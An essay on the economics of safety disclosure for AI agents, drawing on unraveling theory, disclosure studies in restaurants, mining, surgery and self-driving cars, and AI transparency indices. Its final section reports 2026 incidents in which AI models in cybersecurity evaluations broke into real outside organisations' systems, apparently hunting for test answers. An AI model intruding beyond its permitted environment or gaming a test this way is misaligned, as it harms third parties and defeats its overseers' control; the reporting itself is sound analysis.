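Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can be vague about the number, but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. They should also conclude that a box without a label is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way, and so writes the true number on the label.

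The result holds even if Grossman's seller is a monopolist, because the pressure to disclose comes from buyers' suspicion. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) likewise found that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

Unraveling depends on four premises:

1. Sellers know the quality of what they sell.
2. Disclosing it costs nothing.
3. Buyers can verify what a seller discloses.
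4. Buyers read silence as bad news.

Suppose invoice agents differ only in safety, and a fully informed buyer would pay anything from $0 to $100 a month for one, with every value equally likely. Buyers pay a silent seller the average value of all silent sellers' agents. If nobody discloses, that average is $50, so every seller with an agent worth more than $50 publishes its test results. The average for the rest falls to $25, which gives sellers with agents worth more than $25 a reason to publish, and so on until almost everyone has disclosed.

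Now let disclosure cost *c* dollars a month, and let *t* be the value at which a seller gains nothing either way. Silent agents are worth between 0 and *t*, so buyers pay *t*/2 for them, while a seller at *t* who discloses keeps *t* − *c*:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2
*t* = 2*c*

If disclosure costs $10, the bottom 20% of sellers therefore stay silent, and if it costs $30, the bottom 60% do. At $50 or more, nobody discloses. Silence also becomes less informative as the cost rises. At $10, buyers know that a silent seller's agent is worth less than $20, but at $30 they know only that it is worth less than $60.

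Staufer and colleagues found no public internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products in their index. In this example, disclosure would have to cost about $42 a month, nearly half the price of the best agent, to keep that share of sellers silent. The example assumes an even spread of values for simplicity, so this isn't an estimate of real costs. But uploading an existing test result must cost far less than that, so other premises probably fail too.

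### Companies that haven't tested

Grossman's seller knows how many apples are in the box, but the startup may not know how often its agent pays forged invoices. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling stops if some sellers have no information and buyers can't tell which sellers those are. A company with a bad result can then pass for one that never tested, which Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe as riding "on the coattails" of companies that don't know their own risk.

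A few untested companies can protect a surprising number of bad ones. Let disclosure be free again, but let a share *p* of the invoice agent companies have no test results. Their agents are worth $50 on average. The companies that have tested stay silent below some value *t*, which has to equal what buyers pay for a silent company's agent:

*t* = [50*p* + (1 − *p*)(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(*t*/100)]

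The solution is *t* = 100√*p*/(1 + √*p*). If 1% of companies haven't tested, the worst 9% of those that have can stay silent and pass as untested. If a quarter haven't tested, the worst third of those that have stay silent, so half of all companies publish nothing.

The total share of silent companies is √*p*. If companies were silent about 25 of 30 products, about 21 of those products would be untested, and only four would have a poor result that the company was hiding. The real split could be very different, but the calculation shows that a market can be mostly silent with fairly little concealment. This is one more reason to be cautious about accusing companies of safety-washing.

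An untested company would like to prove that it has no test results to hide. If it could, and a quarter of companies were untested, buyers would pay it $50 instead of $33. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that an outside auditor would struggle to certify that a company does not have some piece of information.

### Costs and secrets

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 how a cost of disclosure produces a threshold like 2*c*. The cost can be money or the damage done when competitors learn something useful.

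Cost alone could keep a small company from disclosing. Suppose independent validation of a test result costs $60,000 a year. A startup with 100 customers would pay $50 a month per customer, the level at which nobody in the example discloses. A vendor with 10,000 customers would pay 50 cents, the level at which only the worst 1% stay silent. Buyers would be unfair to the startup if they treated its silence the same way as the larger vendor's.

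The other drawback of disclosure grows with the amount of detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of things that labs could tell outside evaluators about their safeguards, from a high-level list of mechanisms to filter thresholds and classifier weights. The thresholds and weights give much more assurance but could also help attackers. A company that considers only the drawbacks to itself will tend to publish the list.

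### Claims that buyers can't check

Grossman distinguishes a diamond's weight, which anyone with a scale can check, from a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An attack success rate depends heavily on the test, as Anthropic's results for its browser extension showed, so it can easily be closer to the doctor's claim even though it looks as easy to check as a diamond's weight. If buyers can't tell which test a company used, the maker of an unsafe agent can choose an easy test and publish a number as good as a safe agent's, so buyers can no longer use disclosure to tell the two apart.

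Grossman's solution for such cases is a warranty. Buyers may not be able to judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down. The startup could promise to repay any money that its agent sends to a fraudster. This would be cheap for the maker of a safe agent and ruinous for the maker of an unsafe one, so buyers could treat the offer as evidence that the agent is safe. Strict liability, under which a company pays for all the harm its product causes, has a related effect. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that buyers have much less need to know the risk when they know they will be compensated.

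Warranties suit agents imperfectly. Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, but with an agent, the chance of a loss also depends on the wholesaler's payment limits. A company offering a warranty would want to exclude customers who had loosened the defaults, and the two sides would argue over the exclusions. A startup with little cash can also promise far more than it could repay.

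### Whether people read silence as bad news

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the fourth premise in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or say nothing, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high.

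Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. If unraveling had worked, every sender with a 2 or more would have revealed it, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever they saw no number. The researchers also asked players what they believed. Senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average, and the more they expected to gain from silence, the more they withheld. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

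Senders can gain by hiding low numbers even if receivers are only mildly gullible. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 when a sender discloses nothing, a sender with a 1 or a 2 does better by staying silent. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high.

These results count against the theory because the game satisfied the other three premises. Senders knew the number, could reveal it for free and couldn't lie, and receivers knew all of this. Someone buying an agent also has to consider several innocent explanations for a seller's silence. But a corporate purchasing department can ask the seller directly and refuse to buy without an answer, which the receivers couldn't do.

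Feedback matters for buyers of AI agents too. A player who guesses too high and then sees the true number can learn from the mistake. The wholesaler buys an invoice agent once every few years and may never find out its failure rate, so it has little chance to learn what silence usually means. A VoxEU column about the experiment recommends that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence". Surveys such as the AI Agent Index help a little by listing what companies have left out.

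Buyers may not notice that a startup has disclosed nothing about its agent's safety, because its launch page can link to a long system card for the model, which looks like safety information about the agent. Suppose the card leads buyers to value the agent of every company that doesn't disclose at $60. Then every company with an agent worth less than $60 will disclose nothing, even if disclosure is free. Those agents are worth $30 on average, so buyers pay twice what they should. This can happen without the startup saying anything false about its own product.

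The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that buyers will pay more for a safer agent, as they do in the example. If purchasing departments ask only for a SOC 2 report, even a company with excellent test results has no commercial reason to publish them.

### How disclosure might change conduct

Unraveling concerns only what sellers say, but disclosure could also lead to safer agents in at least five ways.

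If buyers pay more for agents with better published results, companies have a reason to improve those results. But with a disclosure cost of $10, this incentive is weakest for the worst products. A company that improves its agent's value from $50 to $55 publishes the new result and earns the extra $5. A company that goes from $10 to $15 is still below the $20 threshold for disclosure, so it publishes nothing and earns nothing for the improvement. Buyers also have little reason to pay for the safety of other people, such as the wholesaler's suppliers, whose confidential emails the agent reads.

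A competitor might read that the startup enforces its $500 limit in the payment service and copy the design. This can work even if no buyer reads the document, but the document has to be specific, because a phrase like "enterprise-grade security" gives a competitor no design to copy.

**Legal exposure.** Deception law gives a company a reason to make a specific promise true or to remove it.

Researchers and journalists can test a published claim and embarrass the company if it is false. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses how publication affects outside evaluators who work inside a lab. Developers may be more willing to let them in if their findings stay private, but then people outside the lab can't judge the scope or quality of the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix serious problems. One compromise in the paper is to give the developer a limited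 time to correct errors and ask for redactions, while the evaluators keep control of the report.

Preparing a disclosure may make an agent safer before anyone outside the company reads it. The person at the startup who fills in the entry on where the bank key is kept may discover that it sits in a file the agent can read, and get it moved. A confidential report to a regulator or a large customer could have the same effect. But a company can also respond to an awkward finding by leaving it out. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to share stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards.

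A company may make improvements while preparing a disclosure statement, before publishing it. Any effect on buyers' choices should appear in sales, and any imitation should appear in other companies' products. A study that finds no change in sales therefore doesn't show that disclosure had no effect.

### A duty to publish can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell make the main economic argument against forcing companies to publish their test results. They argue that a company has more to gain from running a test if it is allowed to keep a bad result private.

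In the invoice-agent market where a quarter of companies haven't tested and disclosure is free, a company that tests publishes its result if it is good. Otherwise it stays silent, and buyers pay it $33 a month. It earns about $56 a month on average, compared with $33 if it doesn't test, so it would pay up to $22 a month for testing. If the law makes companies publish every result they have, buyers know that a silent company hasn't tested, and they pay it $50. A company that tests also earns $50 on average, since good and bad results cancel out, so it gains nothing from testing.

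In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a company that must publish its test results still gains something from testing, because the results help it set its price. They find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers see the bad results as well as the good ones, but companies produce fewer results in total.

The model leaves out an important reason to test agents, which is to fix them. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company chooses its level of care before it learns the risk. But the startup can test its agent, find that it pays forged invoices, and change the harness the same week. This makes a test worth running even if the company has to publish the result, especially if it may also publish the result of a retest after the fix.

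The law can also require the test itself. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would clearly be better if a regulator could control testing perfectly, but regulators know too little to do that. American rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A compulsory test for prompt injection would probably have similar gaps, and its attacks would become outdated much faster than a bicycle brake test.

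### Information about rivals can make a race more dangerous

Disclosure could also do harm by telling competitors how far ahead or behind they are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. How much safety the teams give up depends on how much they dislike losing to each other.

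The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. In the middle column, each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and capabilities vary by up to twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping all precautions. In the right-hand column, each team thinks a rival's success is half as bad as a disaster, and capabilities vary by up to half that advantage.

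| What each team knows | Fierce rivalry, large differences in capability | Milder rivalry, small differences in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. When they know everyone's capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead, while one with a large lead can be careful. In some cases, though, sharing all this information is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

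It also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck to the model and found that public information is usually less dangerous than private information, because rivals who discover a large gap between them compete less. Public information is more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees a win.

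Experimental evidence on voluntary disclosure is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race of at least five rounds and chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind led them to take more risks. Publishing a leading company's progress could therefore make its trailing competitors less careful.

All of this concerns information about capability. Rivals can learn how they compare with a lab from its published benchmark scores, but they learn much less from an attack success rate or a list of known gaps. The race also has a single enormous prize, whereas several companies can sell invoice agents at once.

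*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) explains how safety information can still reveal progress indirectly. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but it also revealed to competitors that such a model existed. In Ding's model, a lab with evidence of a danger decides whether to publish it, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. Labs with the most valuable leads lose the most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

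The model still partly supports voluntary warnings. If a lab's only reward for a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt everyone, it will warn only when the warning reduces that risk by more than the rival's response increases it. Outside rewards can lead a lab to warn even when doing so raises the risk. In Ding's numerical example, roughly doubling the reward raises the share of warnings that make the rival speed up from 61% to 100%, and warnings go from slightly reducing the risk of an accident to increasing it. At the lower reward, adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts that share from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in risk more than six times as large.

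Ding's numbers are illustrative and concern labs with a technical lead to protect. The startup with the invoice agent bought its model from a supplier that its competitors can also use. If it publishes how often its agent accepts forged invoices, it may lose some customers, but it gives its rivals very little reason to hurry.

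## Field studies of disclosure in other industries

Economists have compared restaurants, mines and heart surgeons that had to disclose safety information with similar ones that did not. They used a similar approach to study data breach laws. Automated vehicles are a closer parallel to AI agents, but nobody has measured the effects of disclosure in that industry as carefully.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

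In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result.

Jin and Leslie (2003) combined inspection, sales tax and hospital records and estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5% (*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*). Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

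The hospital figure is the most important evidence, because inspection scores can rise without kitchens getting cleaner. An inspector who knows that a B will cost the owner money may add a couple of points to make it an A.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the 20% figure doesn't hold up. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found a huge salmonella outbreak across southern California that peaked around 1994 and seems to have come mainly from a single egg ranch. Illness was already falling when grading began, and it also fell in places without grades. In 1998 the salmonella rate dropped by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades, and by 20% in Los Angeles. The researchers also applied the original method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades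 that year, and found much the same "effect" there.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness still fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but they found no significant difference from the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have helped neighbouring counties too. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two earlier years of data removes the effect, and that such spillovers would also undermine the original study's design. The critics have the stronger case, since an outbreak explains why illness began to fall years before restaurants had grade cards.

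Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the results on scores and revenue. So there is still evidence that customers paid attention to the grades, but much less evidence that kitchens became cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project describes other research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring among New York inspectors.

*Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study of San Francisco restaurants, suggests that it matters where customers see the information. It found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A prominent warning cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second.

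### Mine safety in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly listed companies, to include their safety records in their financial reports. They also had to file a separate notice whenever an inspector issued an "imminent danger order". All of this information was already on a government website, so *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could estimate the effect of publishing the same facts somewhere more prominent.

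Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes a study that compared mines whose owners had to report safety records to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. The study found that the requirement reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies made real and somewhat costly changes. When a danger order appeared in an SEC filing as well as on the mine-safety regulator's website, mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much as when it appeared only on the website.

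The main difficulty is that the two groups of owners may have differed in other ways. In April 2010, three months before the Act passed, an explosion killed 29 miners at a mine owned by Massey Energy, a listed company. Other listed owners may have felt more pressure to improve than private ones, even without the disclosure requirement. Mines also report their own injuries, so some of the fall in injuries could be underreporting. But citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount.

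This is probably the best evidence that publication can make companies safer. The effect depended on two things that agent companies mostly lack: comparable data, which inspectors were already producing on every mine, and shareholders who could sell their stock. HubSpot and Salesforce have such shareholders, but the startup with the invoice agent doesn't.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

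New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital in December 1990, and later by surgeon. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of risk that databases don't record. A surgeon could therefore improve their published rate by turning away frail patients.

Early studies reported large improvements in New York, but they covered only patients who had the operation. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) also covered elderly heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily select because they arrive as emergencies. It compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

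After New York and Pennsylvania introduced the report cards, their bypass patients were about 4% to 5% less ill than the trend in other states predicted, judging by the patients' hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients showed no such change. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but the increase was only among healthier patients. Among sicker heart attack patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The report cards helped some sicker patients reach teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, on balance, the cards raised costs and harmed patients, at least in the short run.

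Only two states had these report cards, so the result holds only if those states otherwise followed the same trends as other states. When the researchers compared them only with three nearby states, the increase in costs was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients remained. The result also fits a survey the study cites, in which 63% of surgeons said the cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

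An agent company could do something similar. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices and pays 20 of them wrongly. The startup then has it pass the 1,000 most confusing invoices to a clerk, including 12 of the 20 it got wrong. The published error rate falls from 20 to about 9 in 10,000, although the agent is no better at reading an invoice. The wholesaler might welcome the change, since a clerk may catch the mistakes, but it needs to know that the clerk now has 1,000 invoices to handle. The startup should publish the share of invoices that the agent hands back alongside the error rate.

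### Three kinds of disclosure for automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles also release AI products into public places while still finding their flaws. American regulators have tried a voluntary safety document and two kinds of mandatory report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal road safety agency. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving during a test and the human driver takes over.

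| Disclosure | Who asks for it | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety self-assessment | NHTSA, voluntary | The company's account of its approach to 12 safety topics | Any required measurement |
| Crash report | NHTSA, compulsory since 2021 | Crashes that meet set criteria | Miles driven |
| Disengagement report | California, compulsory for companies testing there | Test miles and disengagements | Comparable routes and practices |

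The self-assessments most resemble the safety pages that agent companies publish at launch. NHTSA proposed them in September 2017 and let each company choose its own format and wording. Seven years later, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), 27 of 59 companies in the field had published one. The 27 include two that had only a web page and four whose links no longer worked. NHTSA didn't know of any company that had updated its full document.

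NHTSA estimates that a self-assessment takes 600 hours and costs about $70,000 to prepare. That is very little for a company building self-driving cars, so cost can't explain much of why the other 32 companies didn't publish one. Some of them may have been too new to have much to describe.

The contents of the self-assessments varied a great deal. An investigator for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes, called some "quite detailed and technical" and others "marketing brochures", according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. NHTSA's guidance gave companies no measures for judging whether they had met its safety goals, and the agency didn't evaluate the documents. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* concludes that the self-assessments have "a very limited benefit" and that many lack meaningful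 safety or technical information. But Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* finds that they have generally become more informative over time.

There seems to be no study of whether publishing a self-assessment made a company safer. Uber's history suggests that safety improvements can come before the self-assessment rather than result from it. In March 2018, six months after NHTSA proposed the self-assessments, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. A few months before the crash, the unit had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

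Uber stopped testing the day after the crash. It published its first self-assessment in November and resumed testing in December, with the second operator back, its cars limited to 25 mph, and software that no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber promised to publish more after the NTSB partly blamed its policies for the crash (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). Writing these documents may have helped Uber's staff organise their work, but the crash and the reviews that followed explain the changes much better.

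The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require self-assessments and evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) declined, partly because developers had not agreed on how to judge the information. It called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. In 2025 it kept the same 12 self-assessment topics, although an insurers' research institute had asked it to make companies explain where they would publish crash and mileage data.

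### What the compulsory reports added

NHTSA made crash reports compulsory in June 2021, when it ordered 108 companies to report crashes within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA says timely notice of crashes had been limited and inconsistent across manufacturers before then. The agency extended the deadline to five days in 2025, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*.

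The reports help a regulator decide where to look, but they don't show which company's cars are safest. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that NHTSA's data alone can't give crashes per mile. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, add that several reports may describe the same crash and that some companies have better access to crash information than others. Counts of agent incidents likewise don't show which company's agents are safest.

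California's disengagement reports include mileage, but they are no better for ranking companies. Lin and colleagues explain that companies test different vehicles on different routes and report disengagements differently. The state says the reports are not meant for comparing companies. A company could improve its disengagement rate by testing on quiet suburban roads, much as a surgeon could improve their results by operating on healthier patients. It could also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. California has since adopted broader reporting rules.

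A better comparison needs both the failures and the distance driven. Lin and colleagues cite a study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. It compared their crashes with estimates for human drivers on similar trips. Waymo's mileage records made the study possible, but the company has an interest in the result, so outsiders need to be able to repeat the analysis. An agent company could allow the same kind of check by publishing how many tasks its agent has run, broken down by type and by the permissions the agent had.

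### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, disclosed an incident but omitted part of it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff had also decided to rely on the video alone, so they didn't mention the dragging.

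On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the safety of the cars and misrepresentation. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first written crash reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. It paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

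The fines were small compared with the loss of the permits. The omission wasn't the only reason for Cruise's decline, since its cars had already had other accidents and it was losing a great deal of money. But the case shows why compulsory reporting can have more force than a voluntary safety document. GM had published one of the first three self-assessments, as Traffic Technology Today notes, but regulators couldn't use it to find out what had happened on a particular night. With the crash reports, they had a specific account to check against the video, and California had the power to take Cruise's cars off the road.

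An agent company that left out part of an incident would be much less likely to face this. A robotaxi crash on a city street has witnesses and an injured person, but if the invoice agent sends confidential emails to a stranger, the startup may hold the only logs. The startup also has no permit that a regulator could suspend, although a large customer that discovered the omission could cancel its contract.

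### When disclosure changes what companies do

*The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies* (Weil, Fung, Graham and Fagotto, 2006) compares eight American disclosure systems, including financial reporting and nutrition labels. It argues that disclosure works when it becomes "embedded" in the routines of both users and companies. Users need information that bears on a decision they already make, when they make it and in a form they understand. Their choices must then matter to the company, which has to notice that those choices have changed and connect the change to what it disclosed.

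The mining rules fit this description well, because investors already read SEC filings and companies care about their share price. NHTSA's self-assessments fail at the first step, because few people would look up a federal index before getting into a robotaxi, and those who did wouldn't find comparable figures. The surgeons' report cards show that even a strong response to disclosure can be harmful, because surgeons had an easier way to improve their numbers than operating better.

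The theory has less evidence than its influence suggests. Ho and colleagues point out that a 2007 book by Fung, Graham and Weil relies entirely on the Los Angeles evidence when it treats restaurant grading as the model of well-designed disclosure. The mining and Yelp studies now support the theory better than the Los Angeles evidence does.

The table applies the conditions to agents.

| Condition | Consumer agents | Enterprise agents |
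|---|---|---|
| Information reaches users when they decide | Rarely, because safety documents are separate from the sign-up screen | Often, because purchasing departments ask for documents before signing |
| Users can understand and compare it | Mostly not | Partly, where the buyer has security staff, but vendors don't report a common measure |
| Users can act on it | Yes, by leaving or by refusing to connect an account | Yes, before signing, but switching later is expensive |
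| Their response matters to the company | Only if many users act together | Yes, if the customer is large |

Enterprise agents meet more of the conditions. A bank can refuse to sign a large contract until the vendor supplies an attack success rate for the product in its default settings. Purchasing departments that already ask for compliance certificates could easily add a question about test results. The wholesaler is in a weaker position because it has no security team and its contract is too small for the startup to worry much about losing.

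For consumer agents, the timing of disclosure is easier to fix. People tend to connect a bank card or their full email some weeks after signing up, so the agent could show a short warning or a test result on the screen where they do this. The Yelp study suggests that such a message could affect their choices.

Choosing a single grade for that screen would be harder. Leslie, who co-wrote the Los Angeles study, warned in a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article that the lessons of restaurant grading don't apply everywhere. People want different things from a health insurer, for example, and insurers might work towards the grade even where its criteria were poor. Grading agents raises the same problems. Someone whose agent books restaurants can accept mistakes that would be disastrous in an agent that pays invoices, and a company could train its agent to pass whatever test determined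 the grade.

Users' choices also do little for people who aren't users. The pedestrian in San Francisco hadn't chosen to ride with Cruise, so she depended on regulators to make its cars safer. The wholesaler's suppliers are in a similar position because they can't switch to another agent and may not know that the wholesaler uses one.

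## Evidence that disclosure has changed practice in AI

The evidence from AI has no comparison group like the one in the mining study. Most of it comes from yearly transparency scores and from what the labs did after a run of incidents in 2026. A company can publish more without changing how it works, or change how it works without reducing harm, so it matters whether each kind of evidence shows more disclosure, changed practice or less harm.

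### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that train large AI models on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators range from training data and energy use to risk tests and bug bounties. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), set out the aim of encouraging developers to share more.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
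|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers' search of public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own search for six | 40.7 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is the better evidence that scoring works. The indicators stayed the same, and companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of them, in reports the researchers had requested. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, together with other interventions, was driving improvement. Some of the gain required no change in what companies did, though. Several used their reports to clarify that they didn't use human labour to create training data.

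*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score about 17 points lower than in the 2024 edition. It used rewritten indicators, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. It also scored four companies that were not in the 2024 edition, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points. Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

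Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and changes in the scoring rules can't explain that. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points each. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two by 2025.

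Public scoring seems to increase disclosure while companies are cooperating, but the gain can disappear within a year or two. The three lowest-scoring companies in 2025 hadn't submitted reports. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index also found that companies focused on business customers, such as IBM and Writer, were much more transparent than those focused on consumers. In the AI Agent Index, by contrast, enterprise agents had the largest share of blank safety entries. The two results are compatible because the surveys cover different companies and ask about different things. IBM's record score of 95, for example, largely reflects what it says about its models.

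A company can also earn a point by describing a weak safeguard, so even a rise to 100 would be evidence only of more disclosure.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, broadly, to make products safe before release, to secure their systems and to earn public trust. The commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues.

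*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on these commitments using their public disclosures. The average score was a little over half of the available points, although OpenAI scored 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17%.

A low score could mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise but didn't publish the evidence. The second explanation is quite plausible for the security of model weights, because publishing the details could help thieves. So the study is better evidence of how hard the promises are to check than of how many companies kept them. It also doesn't show whether a company that scored well would have done the same things without promising anything.

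The promises were also narrow. Those made by the first seven companies applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so a startup building an agent on an existing model would have had no obligations even if it had signed.

Outside auditors could make the White House accord of September 2026 easier to check, but only if they publish something.

### How one lab's disclosure led another to search its records

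Events in summer 2026 show much more closely how disclosure can affect a company. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI said it was publishing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and what models could now do. It also had reason to disclose because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and was investigating it, so its source might have come out anyway.

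Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for the search and sets out the dates:

- **23 July:** Anthropic starts the review, finds signs of unintended internet access and stops all its cybersecurity evaluations.
- **24 July:** It identifies three incidents in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations.
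- **27 July:** It notifies its testing partner and the organisations.
- **30 July:** It publishes an account.

The search covered 141,006 test runs. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

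Anthropic's response is good evidence that disclosure changed what a company did. Anthropic hadn't suffered OpenAI's incident and could respond only because it had heard about it. The two-day gap also leaves little time for a regulator or a group of customers to have demanded the search. At OpenAI, it's impossible to separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of the incident, because OpenAI would have had to fix its systems even if it had kept the incident secret.

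The disclosure first prompted the search, which led to more disclosure. The safeguards came later, after Anthropic had found incidents of its own, and those incidents would have been reason enough to add them even without the first disclosure.

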